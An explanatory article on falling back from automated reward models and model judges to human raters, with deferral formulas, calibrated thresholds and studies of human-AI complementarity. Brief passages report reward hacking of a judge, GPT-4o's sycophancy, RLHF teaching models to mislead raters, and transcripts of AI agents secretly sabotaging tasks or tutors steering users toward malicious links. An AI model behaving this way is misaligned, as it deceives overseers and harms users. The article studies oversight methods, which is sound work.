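# When to Fall Back from an Automated Reference Signal to Human Judgement in AI Training and Evaluation

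## Automated signals, human judgement and what falling back means

AI developers have to grade far more model output than people can read. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, every answer gets a rating, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Testing the finished model requires many more ratings. Machines produce most of the ratings for both training and testing. An automated reference signal, or automated signal, is a machine-produced score or verdict that training or evaluation treats as the measure of quality. Automated signals sometimes fail, and the developer must then decide whether people should judge instead, on which cases and by what rule. Fallback means replacing the machine's verdict with a human one.

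The general trend is away from human judgement. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe human judgement as having a shrinking role in training, because long reasoning traces and many-step tasks take people too long to check. They also acknowledge that scores from learned reward models and language-model judges "remain proxies for the intended objective".

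### The signals in use

A reward model is a model that developers train on human preferences so that it can score outputs during reinforcement learning. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer then fits a score R so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{rater picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is expected to pick either one with equal probability. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, a rater is expected to pick A about 88% of the time. Once fitted, the reward model can score any new answer without a rater.

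A model judge is a language model that takes grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and outputs a verdict in the form of a grade or a choice. A programmatic verifier runs a fixed check, such as comparing a final answer with a stored one or executing code against tests, and returns pass or fail. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right, as marked by a verifier or a model judge.

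*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls reward models, rule-based checks and model judges "proxy rewards" because the developer has no access to the true reward. Developers often combine these signals. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, using a reward that gives a model judge's grade nine times the weight of a verifier's pass or fail.

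### What each signal stands in for

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards, with the second and third each serving as a substitute for the one before. The oracle reward, R*, is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating that people give, usually under time pressure. The training reward is an inexpensive automated prediction of the human reward. Raters miss subtle errors and approve of answers that are assertive or long, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same weaknesses and adds errors of its own.

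The paper's experiments are disputed, but the framework is sound whether or not they are valid. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the training set-up and a failed replication in the one setting that was re-run. The post still accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

A verifier doesn't need people to rate the answers, but people write the reference answers and tests it uses, and their mistakes affect its results.

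Fallback therefore replaces a prediction of human verdicts with actual human verdicts, but it still does not reach R*. How much that matters depends on how accurate the people are, and they can be less accurate than the machine. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 paid online raters checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. Individual raters gave the correct verdict 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that the researchers built reached 87.7%, so using the majority vote for every sentence instead would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The verdicts counted as correct also came from human raters, though more careful ones. People also disagree with one another. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators who judged whether a customer-service agent had handled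 a request correctly gave the same label in 84.2% of cases on their first round.

Agreement with people and correctness are different targets, and it is easy to aim at one while describing the other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that the main metric for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of human-labelled comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer highest, and that developers like it partly because it needs no ground truth. A reward model that had learned the raters' bias toward long answers would score higher on this metric as a result.

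Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of launch because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

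When a question is purely one of preference, such as which of two poems people like better, people are right by definition, as Jain and colleagues point out. But much of what developers ask raters to judge mixes taste and fact, and a label such as "better answer" does not separate the two.

### A developer with 500 labels

Suppose a developer compares each new model with the old one on 10,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contains one answer from each model to the same prompt, and a model judge picks the better one. The developer can afford 500 human labels for each new model, where a label is one rater's choice between the two answers in a pair.

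Suppose the judge picks the new model's answer in 5,400 of 10,000 pairs, or 54%. Chance variation in which prompts were sampled gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way (1.96 × √(0.25/10,000), the usual 95% margin). The developer doesn't know how often the judge errs or which model those errors favour. Using human labels on 500 random pairs instead would avoid the judge's errors, but the same formula then gives a margin of 4.4 points, too wide to tell 54% from a tie. If the developer wants three raters on each pair to reduce the effect of individual mistakes, 500 labels cover only 166 pairs.

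The large sample has an unknown bias, and the sample that people label is too small to settle the question by itself.

### Fallback and its neighbours

Suppose that on one pair the judge picks the new answer with a confidence of only 0.55. Under fallback, a human rater reads both answers, and the rater's choice replaces the judge's in the tally. Fallback is easy to confuse with several other ways of handling a low-confidence judgement.

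- Abstaining leaves the pair out, and nobody judges it. *CompOrca* (2026), which ran one model judge five times over a corpus of training examples, dropped every example on which the five passes disagreed. In its validation sample this cut 450 examples to 300 and raised agreement with human labels from 83.3% to 92.0%. No label got better; the unstable ones left.
- Escalation passes the pair to a more expensive judge. If that judge is a person, escalation is fallback. If it is a stronger model, the verdict is still automated and may repeat the weaker judge's mistakes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats the two as alternatives for the same uncertain cases.
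- Auditing sends randomly drawn pairs to raters, the audit sample, to estimate how often the judge errs, while the judge's verdicts stay in the tally. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work with this arrangement: a small set with human and judge labels beside a much larger set with judge labels only.
- Assisting gives the rater machine-made material, such as search results, and leaves the decision with the rater. A developer can combine it with fallback or use it where people were judging anyway.
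- Repairing changes the signal and puts it back to work, for example by retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons or rescaling a judge's confidence.

Fallback works at two scales. On single cases, a rule selects some automated verdicts for replacement and accepts the rest. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid samples that agreed with the majority verdict. They sent every sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or less to people, which came to 280 of 1,918 sentences. The deferred slice is the set of cases that the rule takes from the automated signal, here about 15%, and coverage is the share on which the automated verdict stands, about 85%.

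In whole-signal fallback, the developer stops relying on the signal altogether for some decision. OpenAI faced that choice before the GPT-4o launch. Its automated evaluations and user trial generally looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that their impression should not outweigh the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. Whole-signal fallback has a different drawback from single-case fallback, because the developer with 500 labels would lose 9,500 of its 10,000 comparisons.

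### Four ways a signal becomes unreliable

In uncertain cases, the problem is visible in the automated signal itself, because judges or repeated runs disagree. For example, when a user asks how to decline a dinner invitation politely and both answers are fine, the judge may pick one in three runs and the other in two. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model judges to compare corrections of ungrammatical text. Where humans reached a consensus, the judges' verdict matched it in 77.4% of the pairs on which the judges were unanimous and 57.9% of those on which they split two to one, though the sample was small, with 50 pairs of each kind. *CompOrca* shows a larger drop. Its unanimous labels matched human labels on 97.2% of examples, after reweighting to the make-up of the corpus. Where only one of five passes marked an example as non-compliant, the majority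 label matched the human label just 44.7% of the time, so the dissenting pass matched the human label more often than the other four did.

To route cases by confidence, a developer needs the confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the verdicts are correct. For example, about 80% of verdicts with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Model judges tend to be overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges*, and unanimous judges still disagreed with the human consensus on more than a fifth of the grammar pairs.

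A judge's confidence scores can become unreliable when the inputs change. Suppose a developer checked its judge on English small talk, and the new batch is full of Portuguese tax questions. The judge's confidence still averages 0.9, but only six in ten verdicts are right. The scores alone may not reveal the problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee calibration on a new task from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. To see why, imagine two batches with the same mix of texts and the same scores, where the judge is right half the time in one and always in the other. Any recalibration rule receives identical data and returns identical confidences, so on at least one of the batches it must be off by at least 0.25 on average. Telling the two apart requires labels from the new batch. A few are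 sometimes enough to help. In the same paper, a rescaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for one carried over from an old task.

A new model changes the judge's input. Reusing the judge's error rates from the last comparison would save labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this is justified only if the judge errs in effectively the same way on both models' answers.

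A model in training can learn to exploit the signal. If a judge gives higher grades to answers ending in "I have double-checked this result", training can lead the model to end every answer that way, whether or not the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that this too is a shift away from the data on which the reward model or judge was shown to be reliable. Here, though, training causes the shift and steers it towards the signal's errors. Carried far enough, it becomes over-optimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls. The judge's confidence is a poor safeguard because the answers that exploit its errors are the ones that receive high grades.

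An obvious remedy is to use several judges and watch for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this can detect. Let each judge's error on an answer be c + u, where c is an error that all J judges share and u is the judge's own, independent of the others. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

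The shared error c does not appear in the second expression. With five judges and both variances equal to 1, expected disagreement is 0.8, and it is still 0.8 if the shared variance rises to 10. Adding judges shrinks only the private part of the error. Better analysis of the scores doesn't help either, because an answer that is better by some amount gets the same scores as an answer that all the judges overrate by that amount. Telling them apart requires an outside anchor or extra assumptions.

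A failing reward signal may have indirect symptoms. Ackermann and colleagues show that in one training run against a model judge, the gradient norm (roughly, how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change) rose just as true performance collapsed. They do not claim that this catches every case, since a reward can also be wrong without being steep.

An automated test can be broken or saturated. A coding test is broken if its expected output is wrong, because the verifier then fails every correct program. An arithmetic set that once separated good models from bad is saturated if the old and new models both score 99%. A verifier returns pass or fail with no confidence attached, so a broken item looks like any other until somebody reads it. Saturation is easier to spot because the score is near its ceiling, but a person still has to check whether the last 1% of items are hard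 or mislabelled. Shen and colleagues also list contamination as a benchmark problem, where test material has leaked into training data and produces high scores that look like progress.

Confidence-based fallback thus handles uncertain cases but largely misses the other three. If the developer uses all 500 labels on the pairs where its judge's confidence is lowest, it learns nothing about the judge's mistakes on the other 9,500.

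## Whether human judgement is better where the signal fails

A developer who sends a low-confidence pair of answers to a person is relying on that person to assess it better than the automated judge would. This can work even if people are no better than the judge overall, as long as they are better on the pairs sent to them.

### The condition for a gain

Let q be the share of cases that the rule defers, s the signal's accuracy on those cases and h the accuracy of people on the same cases. Verdicts outside the slice are the same with and without fallback, so they cancel out of the comparison:

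$$\text{gain in accuracy} = q \times (h - s)$$

If the judge is right on 80% of the developer's 10,000 pairs and raters would be right on 75%, letting raters decide every pair would lower accuracy by five percentage points. Deferring to raters only on the 500 pairs where the judge is least confident could still help. If the judge is right on 55% of those pairs and raters on 70%, deferring gives 75 more correct verdicts and raises overall accuracy by 0.75 points. If raters also find these pairs hard and get only half of them right, the same rule lowers overall accuracy by 0.25 points.

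The gain is a net figure. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write it as a difference between two kinds of case:

$$q(h - s) = P(\text{deferred, person right, signal wrong}) - P(\text{deferred, person wrong, signal right})$$

People correct some of the signal's errors but also overturn some of its correct verdicts, so a slice of the data can contain many corrections and still show no net gain in accuracy.

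### Label costs, Chow's reject option and learning to defer

Human verdicts also cost money. If one costs c and a wrong verdict does damage worth L, fallback is worth q[(h − s)L − c] per case in the whole set. It pays only when

$$h - s > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a label costs $2 and an error costs $50, human labels are worth their cost only when people are more than four percentage points more accurate than the signal on the slice. If approving a dangerous plan does more harm than rejecting a safe one, the developer needs a separate L for each kind of error, and accuracy is the wrong comparison.

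An older version of this problem involves no human. A classifier may decline to answer, and each refusal has a fixed cost. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) traces this "rejection learning" back to a 1970 paper by Chow, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes Chow's subject as the trade-off between errors and rejections. If a refusal costs d, a wrong answer costs L, and the classifier's answer has probability p of being right, refusing is cheaper on average whenever (1 − p)L > d. If d is $10 and L is $50, the classifier should refuse whenever p is below 0.8.

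When a developer defers a case to a person, that person can also be wrong. The expected loss from deferring is therefore the cost of the human label, c, plus the expected loss from the person's errors, which varies from case to case. If h(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the person and the signal are right on case x, and L is the loss from an error, the developer should defer when h(x) − p(x) > c/L.

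A single confidence threshold is appropriate when raters are equally accurate on every kind of case. If they are right 75% of the time and c/L is 0.04, the threshold is 0.71. But if their accuracy falls to 50% on hard cases, a hard case with p = 0.6 still falls below that threshold and goes to a rater, even though the judge is more likely to be right.

Learning to defer is a method that tries to identify the cases where people do better than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) studied this problem, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provided a training method with a theoretical guarantee. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes the set-up as a classifier and a function r that determines who decides. The classifier decides when r(x) = 0, the expert decides when r(x) = 1, and the system takes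 the loss of whichever one decided. The expert may know things that are missing from the classifier's input, and so can do better than even the best possible classifier on that input.

Mozannar and Sontag add an extra output, "defer", to a classifier's labels. Training raises that output on examples the expert labelled correctly. They proved that their training objective is consistent, meaning that the policy that minimises it also has the lowest expected loss. The method needs expert answers on the training examples and assumes the expert will keep performing as they did on those examples.

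### A gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a slice that meets the condition. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate than the raters' majority vote overall, but on the 280 of 1,918 sentences that went to people it was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The formula gives

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and adding that to the AI's overall 87.7% gives 89.3%, the accuracy that they measured for the combination. The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = .012). It came about because the raters' accuracy fell more slowly than the AI's as the AI's confidence dropped.

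Fallback removed about 30 errors net. The slice took roughly 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 per sentence, and raters produced about 25 an hour, so removing each error took around two hours of rater time. Whether that time is well spent depends on what the developer does with the labels.

Even perfect raters on the slice would have brought accuracy only to 93.5%. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were in the slice. The other 125 would have remained because the AI was confident about them.

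A more serious worry is that the researchers picked the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences on which they report the result. If one tries many thresholds and keeps the best, luck inflates the winner. Two things make me-too luck an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and when the researchers collected fresh ratings later, the same threshold gave 90.3%. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same ones as before, so the repeat can't show that 0.62 would work on new sentences. Jain and colleagues name the missing separate set as a key limitation. (Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee is a subject of its own.)

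### Almost no gain across several domains

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same idea on 1,586 questions from eight existing benchmarks. The questions cover fact search, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The model was GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's small models. The researchers used 634 questions to rescale the confidences and choose thresholds, then tested on the other 952.

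The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the raters' majority vote on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have gained nearly nine points over the model alone. The best combination gained 0.4 points, or about four questions, which is less than a twentieth of that.

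The researchers also looked at the tenth of each benchmark's questions on which the model was least confident (a fifth for one benchmark). On the 122 of these in the test set, single raters were right 28.4% of the time, a majority vote of raters 35.2%, and the model 37.7%. Using single raters instead of the model on all 122 questions would have lowered accuracy on the whole test set by about 1.2 points, and using a majority vote would have lowered it by about 0.3. The difference between people and the model was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis, so the safer conclusion is that people were no better, not that they were worse.

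| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is this sentence accurate? | Questions from eight benchmarks |
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned for fact-checking | GPT-5-mini |
| Human verdict | Majority of about 5.5 ratings | Majority of 3 answers |
| Threshold chosen on | The evaluation items | 634 separate items |
| All items: AI / people | 87.7% / 80.6% | 68.9% / 49.9% |
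| Low-confidence items: AI / people | 60.5% / 71.3% | 37.7% / 35.2% |
| Combined | 89.3% (+1.6) | 69.3% (+0.4) |

I would put most of the difference down to the task.

A sentence is either accurate or inaccurate, so when the fact-checker's samples split almost evenly it is close to guessing, and anyone who can find a good web page has an edge. In a mixed set of benchmarks, low confidence often means a question is hard for everybody. On 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, neither the model nor the majority vote got any right. The two studies nearly agree on the fact-search questions, which most resemble the Google DeepMind task. Xu and colleagues report that people beat the model by 45% to 30% on the 20 low-confidence questions of this kind, and that fallback raised accuracy on all 180 from 86.7% to 88.3%. The gain is again about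 1.6 points, although it rests on three questions.

Differences between the raters explain less. Both teams hired non-experts through Prolific, a platform for paid online participants. Jain and colleagues did collect more ratings per item, and larger panels vote more accurately. In Shi and colleagues' data, comparing panels of about seven unassisted raters with panels of three assisted raters reversed the apparent effect of assistance. Xu and colleagues also let their "unassisted" raters consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of those answers may repeat a model's mistakes.

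The separate calibration set makes 0.4 points a fairer estimate of what a fixed rule would gain on new questions, but the estimate is very imprecise. When planning the study, the researchers estimated that they would need 1,500 items to detect an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking study, and they tested on 952. They estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points.

One model was a specialist with a search tool and the other was a general-purpose model, and newer models have since surpassed both. The quantity h − s is specific to the signal, the group of raters and the task, so a developer who changes the judge has to measure it again.

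### "The signal is unsure, so ask a person"

An automated signal's low confidence justifies falling back to human judgement only if the signal is wrong more often when its confidence is low. People must also judge those same cases more accurately than the signal does, and reach their verdicts without relying on it.

Low confidence doesn't always mean more errors. A common way to measure how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence that is unrelated to correctness scores 0.5. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the best confidence measure reached about 0.8 on a mixed sample of questions, but on 306 deception transcripts every measure they tried was close to 0.5. In one group of those transcripts, in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging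 its task, the model was right only 59.4% of the time, but its confidence stayed high. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this because it adds no information about which verdicts are wrong.

Even when the signal's confidence tracks its own errors, it may not be much help in predicting people's errors. This mattered a great deal in the study by Shi and colleagues, where raters and models were almost equally accurate. They collected human answers to 3,957 questions from eight safety-related datasets, choosing tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. A vote of three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The raters' vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between the two on each question would have reached 78.0%.

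The researchers then tried to get some of that gain with real rules. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-model pairing. Even when they kept the rule with the best test result for each combination, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Some combinations gained, but no method gained consistently. I read this as strong evidence that weak raters don't explain every failure of fallback, since the raters here were competitive with the model and the rules still failed to select them in the right cases.

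People's errors correlated less with the models' errors (about 0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). A perfect rule for choosing between a person's answer and a model's would therefore have reached 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for choosing between the two models. This gives developers a reason to fall back to a person rather than escalate to another model, provided that some rule can identify the right cases.

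Such a rule might route cases by content rather than by confidence. In one set of conversations, where an AI tutor secretly pursued a harmful goal, Xu and colleagues found that people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a user towards handing over a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links disguised as teaching material. Sending manipulation to people and links to the model might therefore help. In a test by Shi and colleagues, a language model that routed questions by content found more of the useful human corrections than a confidence rule did, but it also overrode more correct AI answers.

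### Better assistance

Broader research on human-AI teams also gives reason for caution. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that teams often do worse than one partner working alone, according to Jain and colleagues' summary. It also found that a gain is more likely where people already outperform the AI. Fallback partly addresses this by trying to give people only the cases they handle better. Another reply is that the teams in such studies had the wrong help or the wrong people.

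Human help can easily make things worse. It can also add nothing. A rater who copies the signal's verdict on every deferred case has h = s, so the formula gives a gain of zero, whatever the rater cost.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on their low-confidence sentences, with separate groups of raters. Unassisted individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of assistance significantly improved accuracy over working unassisted.

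Most of the benefit of evidence came from raters overturning fewer of the AI's correct verdicts. On sentences where the AI was correct, evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference too small to treat as a real effect. At these rates, a rater without evidence would correct about 68 AI errors across the 280 sentences and introduce about 49 new ones, while a rater with evidence would correct about 71 and introduce about 35.

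Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, with 86% accuracy. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong. They over-relied on the assistance, which led them away from correct judgements they would have made alone. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly reduce this over-reliance.

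The highest figure in the study, 91.3%, comes from a follow-up in which several raters judged each sentence with evidence only. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the slice, which by the formula is a gain of about 3.5 points over the AI alone. The evidence probably doesn't account for all of that gain, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, and practice had a separate effect.

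By the third wave of experiments, unassisted individuals scored 74.1% on the slice, and fallback to their majority vote gave 90.3% overall. Adding evidence gave about the same result, 90.5%. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, had been harmless on average for novices, but it now lowered individual accuracy on the slice to 70.0%. A deferral rule that treats human accuracy as fixed would not account for either change.

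Over-reliance also shows up in the other two studies. Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

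To avoid this, Shi and colleagues hid the model's confidence and the order of its candidate answers. Raters' overall accuracy was about the same with the candidates (61.7%) as without them (62.5%). But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without. The researchers did not establish that raters were randomly assigned to conditions, so the candidates may not have caused this difference. Still, a developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss the loss of nearly half of raters' corrections of the model's errors.

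Splitting a task into parts can leave out the question people need to judge. Xu and colleagues had the model break each question into subtasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with fact searches that needed several separate look-ups. But in one deception transcript, where an AI tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link, the model turned the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

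### Better raters

The case for better raters is stronger, although these experiments test it only indirectly. Practice alone raised unassisted accuracy on the fact-checking slice from 67.3% to 74.1%, which increases the gain from single raters from 1.0 to 2.0 points. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) described the raters as weaker fact-checkers than the AI, and the AI as weaker than expert fact-checkers. Xu and colleagues expect that specialists could change their results too, especially on graduate-level science.

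But all three studies used online raters, so none measures what experts would add in cases where the signal has low confidence. Subject expertise might not help much in judging a deception transcript, and an expert who sees the AI's verdict first may over-rely on it too.

The formula can at least be used to estimate what an expert would be worth. If an expert were right on 90% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, fallback would gain 4.3 points instead of the 1.6 from a majority vote of ordinary raters, and would remove about 83 errors instead of 30. The developer could then pay about 2.7 times as much for each expert verdict as for a whole panel of ordinary raters, at the same cost per error removed.

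## Confidence thresholds for individual judgements

A developer who wants to send low-confidence verdicts to people has to choose a confidence threshold. Jain and colleagues never tested their threshold of 0.62 on new sentences. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) describes a way to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In this approach, called selective evaluation, a model judge gives a verdict only when its confidence meets the threshold and otherwise abstains.

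### From 500 labels to a threshold

In this method, a judge compares two answers, and each verdict gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer accepts a verdict if its confidence is at least a threshold, λ. To choose λ, the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of human-labelled pairs from the same source as the pairs to be judged. If several people label a pair, the label is the majority choice.

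The developer also picks a risk limit α and an error level δ. The risk limit is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the accepted verdicts. The error level is the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that lets the disagreement rate exceed α. For example, a 10% limit with 90% assurance means α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

Suppose the developer with 500 labels spends all of them on a calibration set. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the accepted pairs, n, and the pairs among them on which the judge and the human label differ, w. The raw rate w/n may be low by luck, so the developer works out an upper bound on the true rate:

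$$R^{+} = \text{the largest } R \text{ for which } P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le w) \ge \delta$$

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n pairs when the true disagreement rate is R. R⁺ is the highest true rate at which a sample would have this few disagreements at least 10% of the time. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. A threshold passes if R⁺ is no higher than α.

| Threshold | Accepted pairs | Disagreements | Raw rate | Upper bound | Result |
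|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | passes |
| 0.85 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% | fails |

The last row fails even though its raw rate is below 10%. If the true rate at that threshold were exactly 10%, the developer would expect 26 disagreements in 260 pairs, but would see 22 or fewer about 24% of the time. Seeing 22 is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. By contrast, at the 0.90 threshold, a true rate of 10% would give 20 disagreements on average and 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The last row fails partly because its sample is too small. The same raw rate in a larger sample, 85 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, would pass.

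Jung and colleagues test thresholds from strict to lax, stop at the first failure and keep the last one that passed, which is 0.90 here. The order matters because every test has some chance of passing a bad threshold. A developer who tried 50 thresholds and kept the laxest one that passed would have up to 50 chances to accept a bad one. If the developer instead tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, they can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time. The alternative is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tested (the Bonferroni correction), which Jung and colleagues consider too conservative when there are many thresholds.

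The strictest thresholds in the sequence can fail because they accept too few pairs. At these settings, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass, even with no disagreements, because 22 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.1. The developer should therefore start at a threshold that accepts at least 22 pairs, and choose it from the confidence scores without looking at the labels.

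### What the guarantee covers

If new pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs, there is at least a 90% probability that the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 90% or more on the pairs accepted at the developer's threshold. Up to one calibration set in ten gives a threshold that is too lax, and the developer cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

The guarantee is about agreement with people, so the judge can meet it while repeating the labellers' mistakes. It also applies only to the average over all accepted pairs, so the judge could disagree with people on 2% of small talk and 30% of legal questions and still meet the limit if legal questions were rare.

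When a judge compares two models, an acceptable average disagreement rate can hide a bias towards one of them. At the threshold of 0.90, the developer accepts the judge's verdict on 200 of 500 pairs, or 40%, and can expect to accept it on about 3,800 of the other 9,500. Suppose each model should win half of those 3,800 pairs, but the judge wrongly picks the new model in 4% of them and never errs the other way. The new model then appears to win 54% of the time, although the disagreement rate is well within the limit. The accepted pairs are also not a random sample, because they are the ones on which the judge is most confident, and the new model may do better or worse on the rest.

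The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5,700 pairs at all. A method can satisfy it by accepting almost nothing.

### A cascade that stops short of people

Jung and colleagues extend the method to a cascade of judges, starting with a cheap model, Mistral-7B. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then if necessary to GPT-4. They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration pairs on which the earlier judges abstained. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, they divide δ equally among the judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each gets 3.3%, which makes every test harder to pass. Under a 10% limit on disagreement, a judge in the cascade can disagree with humans on at most 12 of 200 accepted pairs, compared with 14 for a single judge used alone.

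They tested the cascade on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They split the data at random into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted verdicts met the target.

| Rule | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0.0% |
| Accept GPT-4 verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
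| Choose GPT-4's threshold by the raw rate on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The rule in the second row, which takes the judge's confidence at face value, misses the target in more than half the runs. The rule in the third row does too, which is more surprising because it uses human labels. It fails because it accepts results like 22 in 260. The calibrated cascade has almost the same coverage and meets the target about as often as the theory guarantees.

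The results were similar on real conversations between users and chatbots. With an 85% target, the cascade covered 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts. On Auto-J, a benchmark where GPT-4 agreed with people 63.2% of the time, the cascade met an 80% target in 90.2% of runs but covered only 42.6% of pairs. Much stronger models have since replaced all three judges. A better judge should raise coverage, but the procedure for setting the threshold stays the same.

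"Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a pair to a stronger model. When GPT-4 also abstains, the pair gets no verdict, as happened to 44.3% of pairs in the summary experiment. Whether to send those pairs to people is a separate decision. At that rate, getting one human label for each would take about 4,430 labels per 10,000 pairs evaluated, and it would improve accuracy only if people judge those pairs better than the last model does. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because one person's choice is a less reliable guide on those pairs. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each pair in a sample of 600 from the chatbot conversations. On average, 90.2% of labellers sided with the majority where the cascade gave a verdict, but only 81.5% did so where it abstained.

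### Measuring a judge's confidence

Any confidence score can be used in this procedure, but a poor one reduces coverage, because confident mistakes force the developer to raise the threshold. Developers commonly use the probability the judge assigns to its chosen answer, or prompt it for a numerical confidence rating. Jung and colleagues found that both overestimate agreement with people. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error was about 0.22 for both scores. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped by confidence. The AUROC, where 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to correctness, was 0.64 for the probability and 0.55 for the numerical rating.

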